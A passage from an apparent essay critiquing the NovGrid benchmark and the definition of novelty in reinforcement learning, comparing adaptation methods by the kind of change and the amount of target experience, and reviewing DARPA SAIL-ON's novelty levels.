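It seems better to reserve the narrow term for changes in the policy's input and to name changes in dynamics separately. Premise 1 is then a sensible stipulation, but it poorly describes how reinforcement learning researchers use the term.

### What changed, and how much experience is allowed

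After giving their definition, Balloch and colleagues add that researchers in domain adaptation usually expect an agent either to adapt extremely quickly or to be robust to the change without adapting. This combines the question of what differs between source and target with the question of how much target experience the agent gets, but any answer to one can go with any answer to the other.

| What changed | No target experience | A little target experience | Long training after the change |
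|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance or viewpoint | DARLA picks up objects in rooms of a new colour | DART uses five demonstrations from a new camera position | Fine-tuning uses 1,716 demonstrations with a new camera |
| Transition dynamics | Domain randomisation prepares a robot for new values of friction or mass | DARC uses a limited number of target runs to work around a disabled joint | PPO takes about 300,000 steps to learn that a different key opens the door |
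| Other agents | Other-Play prepares an agent to play Hanabi with strangers | AdaptPool estimates a partner's type from its actions | KataGo trains on positions from an adversary's trap |

The boundaries between the columns are rough. DARC, for example, uses much less experience in the target domain than training there from scratch would, but far more than five demonstrations.

The middle row matters most for the NovGrid argument because it includes zero-shot responses to changed dynamics. One fixed policy can work if the dynamics don't change too much. The Decision Adapter (Beukman et al.) goes further by using a hypernetwork to adjust the policy to a context such as the robot's mass, so the robot can respond differently to the same state when it carries a load. This requires no runs in the target and no further training, but someone has to measure the mass, so a method with no target experience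 may still use information about the target.

Balloch and colleagues contrast domain adaptation, which they place in the first two cells of the top row, with novelty adaptation. Their own novelty adaptation experiment belongs in the last cell of the middle row. These cells differ in both the kind of change and the amount of experience the agent gets after it, so PPO's slow recovery after the key changed can't show that dynamics are harder to adapt to than appearance. To test that, an experimenter would have to make the two kinds of change comparable in size and give the same agent the same amount of experience after each.

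### How much of novelty NovGrid tests

NovGrid, by Balloch and colleagues, covers much less than the definition of novelty that accompanies it. It keeps the format of actions and observations, the agent's mission and the external rewards the same. The goal may move to another square, but the task is still to reach it. NovGrid therefore doesn't test agents that gain an arm, lose a camera or receive a new assignment.

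Balloch and colleagues also leave changes in other agents to future work, including an opponent changing strategy or becoming cooperative, so only the definition supports this part of their claim.

Other novelty researchers do include it. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a programme on novelty called SAIL-ON. According to *NovPhy* (2023), the programme defined novelties as situations that violate an agent's assumptions about the world outside it, including other agents and their interactions. Its working group sorted novelties into eight levels: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, environments, goals and events. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) presents a version in which "actions" are the behaviour of external agents, such as an opponent's new tactic, whereas in NovGrid they are what the agent itself does, such as walking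 faster.

The eight levels can also overlap. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) describes them as intended to be mutually exclusive, but the military paper notes that some novelties fit more than one level. For example, an opponent that begins to cooperate might have new goals, new behaviour or both.

*Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (2023) relaxes another of NovGrid's restrictions. It allows entirely new actions whose requirements and effects the agent has to discover by interacting with the world.

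In his 2024 dissertation, Balloch still restricted the framework to sudden changes that affect a single agent. He named changes in other agents' behaviour as one of the most common sources of novelty that it does not model well. His example is a recommender system whose users' preferences change, sometimes because their circumstances have changed and sometimes for no outside reason.
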